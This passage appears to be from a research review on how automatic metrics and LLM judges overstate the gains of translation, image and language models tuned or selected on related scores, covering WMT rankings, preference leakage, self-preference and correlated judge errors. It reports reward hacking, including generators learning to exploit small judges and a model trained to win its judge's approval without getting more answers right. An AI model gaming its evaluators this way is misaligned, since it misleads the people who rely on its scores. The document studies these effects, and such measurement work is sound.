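Each translation was rated by only one person, who also rated every other version of the same segment. The rater's strictness therefore largely cancels out when versions are compared, but personal preferences and mistakes can still affect the result. In a separate test in *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of their scores for a single translation averaged about 16 points, and the typical annotator agreed with an expert-revised consensus on only 55% of pairs. With 400 segments per language pair, Kovacs and colleagues could have missed a small real gain.

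Greedy decoding is also a hard baseline to beat, because random samples are often worse than translations from decoding methods that look for probable output. Selecting samples with a metric might therefore give much better translations than picking at random, yet only match greedy decoding. The result shows that the neural scores overstated the gain, but it does not show that the metrics were uninformative about quality.

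Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by minimum Bayes risk decoding, even with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues think their results may differ because translation models have improved. Older models often wrote awkward sentences, so choosing a fluent candidate improved the translation. Gemini 1.0 Pro already wrote fluently, so there was less to gain and the loss of accuracy mattered more. This explanation is consistent with the inflation formula, in which shared error matters more when the candidates differ less in real quality.

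The study tested one generator, now several generations old, and never trained it on a metric, so its exact results may not apply to current systems. More recent evidence comes from WMT, an annual conference that runs translation competitions, where many teams now train on metrics or use them to select outputs.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT in 2025

Before the human ratings for 2025 were ready, the organizers published an automatic ranking so that teams could write their papers. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that it might favor systems that had used metrics to choose their outputs. To limit the bias, they averaged scores from XCOMET-XL, MetricX, CometKiwi and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which both used a grading prompt called GEMBA-ESA. But some teams had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward.

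Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs. Human raters placed it first, or statistically tied for first, in only two of the 16 pairs they assessed. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suggest that its training rewards may explain the difference. The team had trained it with XCOMET-XXL and with GEMBA using the language model DeepSeek V3. The automatic ranking used a smaller XCOMET and different language models as judges, so the rewards and metrics were closely related but not identical.

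The table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall with human raters. Shy-hunyuan-MT had an automatic rank of 1.0, the best possible, in every row.

| English to | Automatic rank of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human score of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human score of Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 1.8 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| Estonian | 2.5 | 78.8 | 70.3 |
| Japanese | 2.5 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
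| Russian | 4.4 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| Chinese | 4.0 | 83.8 | 88.2 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system. In ten language pairs, raters ranked it best among open models with at most 20 billion parameters. Training on metrics may well have improved it, but without human ratings of the model before that training, nobody can calculate how much of its metric gain reflects better translation.

The gap was wider for Laniqo, a system that used minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation. For English to Czech, its XCOMET-XL score was 0.608, second only to Shy-hunyuan-MT's and well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.574. Human raters gave it 66.1 points, compared with 88.7 for Gemini, and placed it 18th of 20. The two LLM judges also scored it well below Gemini, but it still outranked many systems on the trained metrics.

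Other differences between the automatic and human rankings had little to do with tuning. For English to Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics, but the raters gave it 3.2 out of 100 and gave GPT-4.1 77.0. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that quality estimation metrics probably miss because their input doesn't specify the target language or dialect. This resembles the surrogate failures in which a treatment caused harm that the surrogate did not measure.

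The organizers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would rate, about 18 per language pair, because they lacked the resources to rate everything. A system with an inflated score could take the place of a better one, whose translations raters would never see.

### Changes in 2026

The organizers changed this for 2026. In its rules, WMT (2026) promised human evaluation of all systems except obviously broken ones and, if too many teams entered, possibly the weakest. It also stopped publishing a preliminary automatic ranking. To control the cost, the organizers planned to collect fewer ratings for systems that raters were already scoring poorly.

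*Hy-MT3* reproduces results on how well automatic metrics matched the 2026 human rankings of systems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best LLM judges reached about 0.92 and chrF reached 0.89. The neural metrics did worse, with 0.86 for COMET22, 0.82 for XCOMET-XXL and 0.72 for CometKiwi22. Competitors that tuned on neural metrics may have contributed to this, but there are other explanations. Raters counted ignored instructions as errors, and COMET does not take the instructions as input. The references were also unusual. According to WMT's (2026) description of the automatic metrics task, they were machine translations that people had edited or that the organizers had selected and reviewed automatically. chrF might do worse with references that people wrote from scratch.

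Some teams have replaced neural metrics with LLM judges for selection too. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took translations of each text by eight systems from the 2025 competition and tried to pick the one human raters had scored highest. A random choice would be right 12.5% of the time, and none of the neural metrics they tested exceeded about 18%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the translations in pairs, was right 20% of the time for English to Chinese and 36% for English to Russian. The human scores were noisy, since raters' scores correlated at only 0.23 and 0.36 for these two language pairs.

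For their 2026 entry, Wu and colleagues generated candidates with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select among them. The top official metric in that year's competition used Gemini 3.6 Flash. If that metric graded their entry, the selector and the grader would again be closely related models, this time both LLM judges.

*Hy-MT3* may contain an example of the same bias. Its main metric averages the scores of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On that metric, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in reasoning mode is the best translator tested, scoring 94.1 points, two more than the next model. It falls to fourth when GPT-OSS-120B is the judge, but the grading instructions also differ, so bias toward its own translations is only one possible reason for the drop.

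## Image generators trained on preference scores

In their translation experiments, Kovacs and colleagues used metrics only to choose among a model's outputs. Several teams have gone further and tuned image generators on preference scores. They then measured the results with other kinds of score, and a few teams also asked people to judge the images.

### Tuning on one score at a time

Ban and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium several times with Flow-GRPO, using a different reward each time. They took 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts from a public leaderboard where users compare image generators.

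One measure was faithfulness, the share of a prompt's requirements that an image meets. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google language model, turned each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, and the vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B answered them for each image. If the prompt asks for a red cat and the image has no cat, the question about the cat's color also counts as failed. Qwen's answers matched a human annotator's on 91.9% of 1,810 questions about images from an untuned generator.

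After 1,000 training steps with HPSv3 as the reward, the average HPSv3 score had risen by 33% and faithfulness had fallen by about 14%. The 33% increase means little by itself because HPSv3's zero point is arbitrary, whereas a faithfulness score of zero means that an image meets none of the requirements. Using faithfulness as the reward raised faithfulness by 8% but did not raise HPSv3 or PickScore.

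Ban and colleagues used Gemini-3-Flash as an outside judge to compare two models' images for the same prompt on faithfulness, rendered text and overall quality. They gave it each pair in both orders. The table shows how often it preferred the tuned model to the base model, for Stable Diffusion and for FLUX.1-dev, another open generator.

| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
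| PickScore | 52.2% | 60.8% |
| HPSv3 | 32.9% | 50.7% |
| ImageReward | 32.8% | – |
| Weighted sum of four rewards | 38.2% | 51.0% |

Tuning FLUX on PickScore helped, and tuning it on HPSv3 or the weighted sum did no harm by this measure. Tuning it on ImageReward may have done some harm. On a separate set of 310 long prompts, FLUX tuned on ImageReward met 42.5% of the requirements, compared with 44.6% for the base model.

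It is not clear why FLUX held up better. Its training ran longer and had no penalty for moving away from the base model, which should have made damage more likely. Ban and colleagues repeated the comparisons with new images from the same tuned models and got nearly the same results, but this does not show how much the results would differ after a second training run.

### Why combining four rewards did not help

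The weighted sum combined PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores both looks and prompt following. On Stable Diffusion, the sum did no better than the average of the three separate results in the table (39.3%), even though the scorers' different backbones might have made their errors cancel.

Ban and colleagues think all four rewards favor attractive images over faithful ones, and that summing the rewards strengthens this bias. That fits the Gaussian model, in which averaging removes only the errors the scorers do not share.

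Another possible explanation is that one reward varied more than the others and dominated the sum. But Ban and colleagues had chosen the weights to balance the rewards' scales, and another of their experiments suggests that how rewards are combined matters less than which rewards are used. They tuned a generator on PickScore and the faithfulness checklist together. Rescaling each reward separately before adding them beat a plain sum in only 51.3% of comparisons, but the model tuned on these two rewards beat the one tuned on the four-reward sum in 71.7%. In translation, too, the ensemble that worked included word-overlap metrics, which probably make different mistakes from neural ones.

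*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports a similar result from a later experiment, which applied a published recipe to FLUX.2-dev, a newer generator. The recipe combines PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIPScore, which all run on CLIP, and in some stages adds rewards for correct objects or legible text. The tuned model beat the base model in 29.0% of comparisons judged by Gemini-3.5-Flash and 39.6% of those judged by GPT-5.4. A model tuned on PickScore alone won 46.1% and 51.7% respectively, although its training also differed in other ways.

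### What the human votes add

Ban and colleagues also collected 1,899 human votes on the Stable Diffusion images. Voters saw two images side by side, in random positions, and had to choose one without knowing Gemini's verdict. One image always came from Ban and colleagues' own model, which was tuned on PickScore and the checklist, so voters never compared the models tuned on HPSv3, ImageReward or PickScore alone with the base model.

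An indirect comparison is possible because people did compare the base model with Ban and colleagues' model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, dividing one set of odds by the other gives the missing comparison. People preferred Ban and colleagues' model to the base model by 425 votes to 335, and to the HPSv3-tuned model by 119 to 70. The odds that people would prefer the HPSv3-tuned model to the base model are then

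$$\frac{425/335}{119/70} \approx 0.75$$

which corresponds to a 43% chance. The same calculation works for the other rewards, and also for Gemini's verdicts, where the direct comparison is available as a check.

| Reward | Votes for Ban and colleagues' model over this one | Preferred to base by people (estimate, 95% interval) | Preferred to base by Gemini (estimate) | Preferred to base by Gemini (direct) |
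|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 154 of 274 | 50% (43–57%) | 51% | 52% |
| HPSv3 | 119 of 189 | 43% (35–51%) | 31% | 33% |
| Sum of four | 170 of 242 | 35% (28–42%) | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward | 213 of 223 | 6% (3–10%) | 31% | 33% |

For Gemini, the estimates are within two points of the direct results, so the method seems sound. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they are calculated as if every vote were independent. People apparently saw no gain from tuning on PickScore, and tuning on the sum of four rewards clearly did harm. They probably liked the HPSv3-tuned model less than the base model, but the votes do not rule out a tie.

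Tuning on ImageReward harmed the model much more than Gemini's verdicts suggest, and the checklist scores showed none of the harm. On the 310 long prompts, the tuned model met 33.1% of the requirements and the base model met 32.8%. Ban and colleagues suspect that people noticed visual artifacts that counted for less in Gemini's verdicts.

The reward and the judge may also overlap. Gemini-3-Pro generated the checklist used to reward Ban and colleagues' own model, and Gemini-3-Flash judged the results. If the two Gemini models misinterpret prompts in the same way, the judge would unfairly favor Ban and colleagues' model.

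Human voters preferred Ban and colleagues' model to all six alternatives. It beat the base model 55.9% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Its advantage is therefore not just an artifact of using Gemini for both training and evaluation.

The votes do not show how much the overlap inflated that advantage. Gemini preferred the model to the base 60.9% of the time, nearly twice as far from an even split as the human result, and it favored the model more than people did in five of the six comparisons. Shared errors could explain this, but so could Gemini giving more weight to faithfulness than people do. One comparison is evidence against shared errors as the whole explanation. Gemini favored Ban and colleagues' model over a rival by more than people did, even though the rival had been trained on images chosen partly by the same checklist.

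Ban and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write the questions instead of Gemini-3-Pro, and the ranking of 11 commercial generators barely changed. But the test included no generators tuned on the checklist, and a shared error would matter most for those.

### Which other scores rise

If a metric from outside the reward's family also rises, the gain is more likely to be real. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* tracked eight metrics while tuning Janus-Pro-1B, a small image generator. With HPS v2 as the reward, HPS v2 and the aesthetic score rose, while two measures of whether the image matched the prompt fell. With an object detector or a prompt-matching model as the reward, each reward raised its own score, while the measures of how the images looked fell.

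A shared backbone did not fully predict which metrics would rise. PickScore uses the same CLIP network as HPS v2 but did not rise consistently.

PickScore did rise in another generator, FLUX.1-dev. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned it on HPS v2 and, separately, on UnifiedReward. They treated PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score as independent measures of image quality. The last three rows of the table are tests of whether images contain what the prompt asks for.

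| Score | Base model | Tuned on HPS v2 | Tuned on UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.88 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.31 |
| GenEval | 62.9 | 59.3 | 67.3 |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.2 | 46.8 | 50.2 |
| UniGenBench | 61.3 | 58.8 | 63.6 |

After tuning on HPS v2, all three quality scores rose, scores on all three content tests fell, and the images became oversaturated. A developer who looked only at the quality scores would have seen three confirmations of the gain. Two of those scores came from scorers that use CLIP, as HPS v2 does, so they could improve together without independent evidence of a benefit, like bevacizumab's two scan-based endpoints.

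Tuning on UnifiedReward raised every score in the table, but the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style, which Wang and colleagues found by looking at them. The content tests did not measure darkness, and the quality scores evidently did not penalize it enough.

They traced part of the damage to the training method. Flow-GRPO divides the differences between images' rewards by the spread of rewards in the group, so four images that score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 influence training as strongly as four that score 0, 1, 2 and 3. Tiny errors in the reward can therefore have a large effect. Replacing each image's UnifiedReward score with the share of the other images in its group that it beat greatly reduced the dark drift. It is less certain why this worked, because the method rescales these shares in the same way, so tiny differences still count. It may have helped by limiting the influence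 of unusually high scores.

Metrics from different families can also share a weakness. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* paired 202 images with visible faults, such as duplicated limbs, with clean images for the same prompts. HPS v2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance, and the aesthetic score did so in only 42%. ImageReward did best of the eight existing scorers, at 68% with ties counted as half. Training on any of the study's rewards produced images with such faults, which most of these metrics would detect poorly.

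All the tuned generators still beat the base model on WISE, a separate benchmark. Tuning on HPS v2 raised the realism score from 0.36 to 0.45 and the overall score from 0.28 to 0.36. Janus-Pro-1B is a weak generator, so it may have had more room for real improvement than FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5. The higher WISE scores are consistent with the faulty images if tuning improved most images but introduced new faults in others.

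### The same human choices on two backbones

HPSv3 and DiT-Reward were trained on the same human choices and predict preferences almost equally well, although HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model and DiT-Reward on an image generator. On the benchmark from Ma and colleagues' dataset, HPSv3 predicts the human choice 76.9% of the time and DiT-Reward 77.6%. On the benchmark from that dataset's predecessor, the figures are 85.4% and 85.6%.

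In the two tuning runs by Yang and colleagues, the same generator shifted toward stronger colors with HPSv3 and sometimes toward muted ones with DiT-Reward. The table shows the average overall scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash gave the images across 18 checkpoints from each run.

| Judge | Base model | Tuned on HPSv3 | Tuned on DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
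| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.53 | 6.61 | 7.02 |

The model tuned on DiT-Reward scored higher on realism than the one tuned on HPSv3, by 0.38 points with GPT-5 as the judge and 0.62 with Gemini. The HPSv3 model scored about 0.1 points higher on following prompts with both judges. Yang and colleagues suggest that an image generator has learned more about how scenes and bodies fit together, while a vision-language model has learned more about following text.

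The judges give conflicting results on whether tuning on HPSv3 helped at all, and no people rated the images. The two rewards also take different inputs. DiT-Reward scores the generator's internal representation, while HPSv3 scores the finished picture, so the backbone may not be the only cause of the difference in results.

The two rewards could have different effects despite their nearly identical validation results. A metric with a different backbone could reveal some errors specific to the reward's backbone, such as HPSv3's tendency to give more saturated images higher scores.

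### When each method has a related judge

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows the effect of a related judge more directly, with a comparison that people checked by hand. It compares two ways of getting correct images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: tuning the model with Flow-GRPO, using an object detector as the reward, and having a vision-language model choose the best of 16 images from the base model. The reward was not a preference score, but the results are easier to check. The 398 prompts asked for things like a certain number of objects or one object to the left of another, so people could label each image as correct or wrong with little disagreement.

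According to the human labels, the tuned model was 5.5 percentage points ahead. Two automatic judges then scored the same images, and compared with the human labels, each favored the method that had used the same kind of model as the judge. One judge used an object detector, as the reward did, and showed a lead almost twice as large. The other was a vision-language model, like the one that had chosen the best-of-16 images, and showed no lead.

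The detector-based judge rejected more of the base model's correct images than of the tuned model's, so its sensitivity was lower on the base model's images. The vision-language judge accepted more of the mistakes that the selecting model had made, which lowered its specificity on those images. These differences in sensitivity and specificity are the two shifts in Schultzberg's formula for a judge that is less accurate on one system.

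The detector-based judge used a different detection network from the reward but applied the same rules for deciding whether an image was correct, so it could still share the reward's errors. Bhatnagar had planned to count an image as correct only if both judges passed it. This stricter rule put the tuned model 9.3 points ahead, while a second human check put it 6.5 points ahead, so requiring both judges to agree did not remove the distortion.

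The tuned model still had a real advantage, mostly on prompts about position. On these, a person who looked through eight images from the base model found a correct one 52% of the time, while a single image from the tuned model was correct 92% of the time. Scores from the judge related to the reward correctly showed that tuning had improved the model but misstated the size of the improvement.

### Tuned generators that people preferred

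Preference scores can contribute to gains that people notice. Mao and colleagues' evaluators liked how images from a PickScore-tuned generator looked, and voters preferred Ban and colleagues' model, which was trained with PickScore as half of its reward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports the largest test so far. It introduced a preference model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, the leaderboard that also supplied Ban and colleagues' prompts.

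Even with that much data, the preference model alone was not enough. Gemini-3.5-Flash chose the FLUX.2-dev model tuned on it over the base model in 50.7% of comparisons, and GPT-5.4 did so in 41.7%. For Ideogram 4, another strong generator, the figures were 26.6% and 28.5%, although that run also used a reward for legible text. These figures probably overstate the tuned models' performance, because the researchers reported the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same test prompts. As training continued, the reward kept rising while faithfulness fell further below the base model's.

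The results improved when the researchers added checklists of what each prompt required and, for some prompts, of what the image should leave out. Their final FLUX.2-dev model also averaged in the weights of a version trained with detectors for known faults. In blind voting on the leaderboard, its rating was 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the base model. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 69-point gap means that people would prefer the tuned model about 60% of the time:

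$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-69/400}} \approx 0.60$$

Gemini and GPT-5.4 had estimated that preference at between 57% and 66%, depending on the judge and which preference score the training used. So the automatic judges were roughly right about this model. Ideogram 4 started from a higher rating and gained less, about 20 points.

The preference score was an important part of the reward. When FLUX.2-dev was tuned with only the faithfulness checklist, Gemini chose it over the base model 36.6% of the time, and adding the new preference model to the reward raised this to 58.9%. More preference data also helped. With the checklists included in the reward, Gemini chose the tuned model 53.7% of the time when the preference model was trained on 10,000 votes and 64.2% when it was trained on all the votes.

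Arena Intelligence, the company behind the research, also runs the leaderboard and trained its preference model on earlier votes there. The leaderboard result is therefore good evidence that Arena's voters like the tuned model, but weaker evidence that people with different tastes or needs would.

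## Language models trained and graded by related judges

Developers can use the same LLM to write a language model's training examples, choose between its outputs and grade the finished model. If the grader is related to the LLM that shaped the training, its grades may reflect the model's resemblance to that LLM as well as the model's quality.

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers and a judge then grades the student. It distinguishes three ways the teacher and judge can be related. They can be the same model, or one can inherit from the other by being fine-tuned from it or trained on its outputs. They can also belong to the same model family, such as two versions of GPT, which usually share an architecture and much of their training data.

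To measure the resulting bias, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The judges then compared the trained models' answers in pairs on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i. For two teachers i and j who also serve as the judges, the preference leakage score is

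$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right]$$

where Aᵢ is the average of the two judges' win rates for student i, and Aⱼ is the same for student j. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's 55.1% of the time, but Gemini preferred the GPT-4o student only 36.8% of the time. The average is 45.95%, so GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points above it. For Gemini's student, the figures are 63.2% and 44.9%, and Gemini's is 9.15 points above the average of 54.05%. The score is therefore

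$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{9.15}{45.95}+\frac{9.15}{54.05}\right]\approx 18.4\%$$

The score measures how far the two judges disagree in favor of their own students, but it would be the same if one judge were fair and the other had all the bias. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favored its own students most relative to the majority judgment of these annotators, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. A win rate based on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so this check could confirm a large bias but could not reliably rank small ones.

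The bias shrank as the relation became more distant. These scores are for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% and 22.3% (two versions) |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older judges | 2.8% |

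In the second row, one Mistral model was trained to imitate GPT-4o or Gemini, and another was trained to imitate the first, so the preference persisted through two rounds of imitation. The low score in the last row may also be partly because the older judges were weaker. A judge that decides more at random gives win rates closer to 50%, which lowers the score.

Even the closest relation did not always produce a bias. When GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students, the scores were −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. Li and colleagues suggest that some teachers have a more distinctive style, which gives students more to copy. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which supports this explanation, although rewriting may also erase some real differences. When asked to identify their students, the judges did about as well as guessing,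 while a small classifier trained for the task could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

The test closest to preference tuning gave a much lower leakage score, 5.2% compared with 23.6% for imitation. In this test, the student wrote two answers to each prompt, the teacher chose the better one, and the student trained on those choices. Choosing between a student's own answers probably passes on less of the teacher's style. But the student wrote all its answers before this training began, so it had little chance to find errors in the teacher's judgment.

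### Small judges that learned from the final grader

Liu and colleagues gave their models that opportunity in the experiment with small judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 of gpt-oss-120b's grades. Three generators then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, writing new answers throughout.

The generators that earned high grades from gpt-oss-120b for bad answers had trained against small judges that learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The generators' grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, as they found outputs that exploited the judges. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-V2 but scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, which include software and math problems. A second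 version, tuned with a small judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, compared with 92.4% and 86.8% for OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model.

Generators tuned on small judges trained without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning received low grades from that model. An unmodified Qwen3-4B judge, which can also reason, produced only limited gains. Giving a non-reasoning judge a list of criteria written by gpt-oss-120b improved its agreement with gpt-oss-120b but did not change the outcome. Neither reasoning nor close agreement was therefore enough to produce outputs that gpt-oss-120b overrated, which suggests that the small judge had to learn how gpt-oss-120b reached its grades.

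GPT-4.1's verdicts are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, while gpt-oss-120b scored each answer alone. But OpenAI made both judges, so they may share weaknesses that judges from other companies lack, though the exploit might also have worked on those judges.

### Self-preference and weak judgment

A judge can also overrate its own answers, a tendency researchers call self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked one another's answers along with their own. On average, each model placed its own answer 1.22 positions closer to first than the other judges did, and even the models with the weakest answers favored their own.

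In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often mistook poor judgment for self-preference. A judge that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one may do so because the question is too hard for it, as it was when it answered. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer just as often, it has no special preference for its own.

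On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points more often than it chose others'. Across 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also occurred with other models' answers. After accounting for this, about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant, and larger models tended to retain more self-preference.

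This correction identifies a preference for the judge's own work, but it also subtracts errors that models share. If a judge and another model believe the same falsehood, the judge will approve it whoever wrote it. Kim and colleagues found that language models often do choose the same wrong answer. A judge with no self-preference can therefore still exaggerate the gain of a model tuned on a related reward. (For open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues also relied on other LLMs to decide which answer was better, so errors common to all LLMs could affect the labels.)

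The criticism applies less directly to preference leakage. A judge that makes random mistakes would not favor its own student over another judge's student, so weak judgment alone should not produce a positive leakage score.

Much of the remaining preference may depend on familiar writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models graded sets of story requirements that models had selected from a common list. These sets had no writing style, and self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know which model had selected a set. It returned when the researchers labeled a set as the judge's own, even if the label was false.

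### Wrong answers that convince many judges

In mathematics, a judge's mistakes are easy to check. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school-level word problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct solutions. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of its answers to favor those it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model's extended reasoning was turned off to keep its accuracy low.

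On 1,319 test problems, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval rather than from the training method.

Judges from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers, although none of them were used in the training. The last column shows the relative drop in each judge's rejection rate for wrong answers. For example, Qwen3-4B rejected 35% of them before training and 9% afterwards, a drop of 73%.

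| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Share of rejections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used as the reward) | 65% | 91% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 17% |

Relatedness alone does not explain the results, because Gemma and Llama would then both have changed little. Llama did change least, but Gemma, which Google developed, lost a larger share of its rejections than the two bigger Qwen models. The training seems to have produced errors that many models fail to reject, and family may have had an additional effect.

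Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both the generator and the judge, and the inflation appeared in three of five runs. In those three, approval rose by 16 to 21 points with no clear change in accuracy. Approval did not rise in the other two.

### Why the gap nearly vanishes for accurate models

The gap between approval and accuracy depends on how many wrong answers there are to approve. If a share p of answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share f of the wrong ones and rejects a share m of the correct ones, then

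$$\text{approval}-\text{accuracy}=(1-p)\,f-p\,m\;\le\;1-p$$

If a model is 20% accurate, approval can exceed accuracy by as much as 80 points. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, its accuracy on a related set of problems started at 84%, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model was 89% accurate, and approval stayed about 4 points below accuracy.

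The gap can be small even when the judge is unreliable. In the run with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Only 16% of all answers were wrong, so the wrong answers it accepted made up about 9% of the total, which accounts for almost the whole gap. The same judge could overstate progress much more on problems near the limit of the model's ability, because more of the answers would be wrong. Developers often most want to measure improvement on those problems.

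### Why a vote does not remove shared errors

If one judge accepts a wrong answer, a developer might hope that others will reject it. Zhou shows why this often fails. Let s be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let qᵢ(s) be the chance that judge i accepts it. Assume that every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, and that their votes are otherwise independent. The chance that three judges all accept a wrong answer is then

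$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[q_1(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_2(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_3(s)]$$

Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and half do not. Each judge accepts 80% of the plausible ones and 20% of the others, or 50% overall. Three fully independent judges would all accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. With plausibility in common, they do so 26% of the time, because

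$$\frac{0.8^3+0.2^3}{2}=0.26$$

If tuning makes 90% of the wrong answers plausible, the figure rises to 46%. Adding judges and taking a majority vote would let more of the plausible wrong answers through, 90% with three judges and 98% with nine. Requiring all nine judges to accept an answer would stop most of them, but would also reject 37% of correct answers if each judge independently accepted 95% of those.

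Zhou's data fit this account. After the training, Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 47% if their votes were independent. Using the panel as the reward did not help either. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Panels have less independent information than their size suggests even when nobody has tuned a model against them. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, their votes are worth about

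$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of them.

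Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42, while those of three Gemini models correlated at 0.40. The errors of leading models and small open ones correlated at only 0.07, but judges can make different errors because some are less accurate. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, yet the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

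### Judges that answer first

The argument against voting assumes that the judges react to how plausible an answer looks. A judge that works out its own answer can avoid this problem. Zhou found that Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the solution, but accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the given one.

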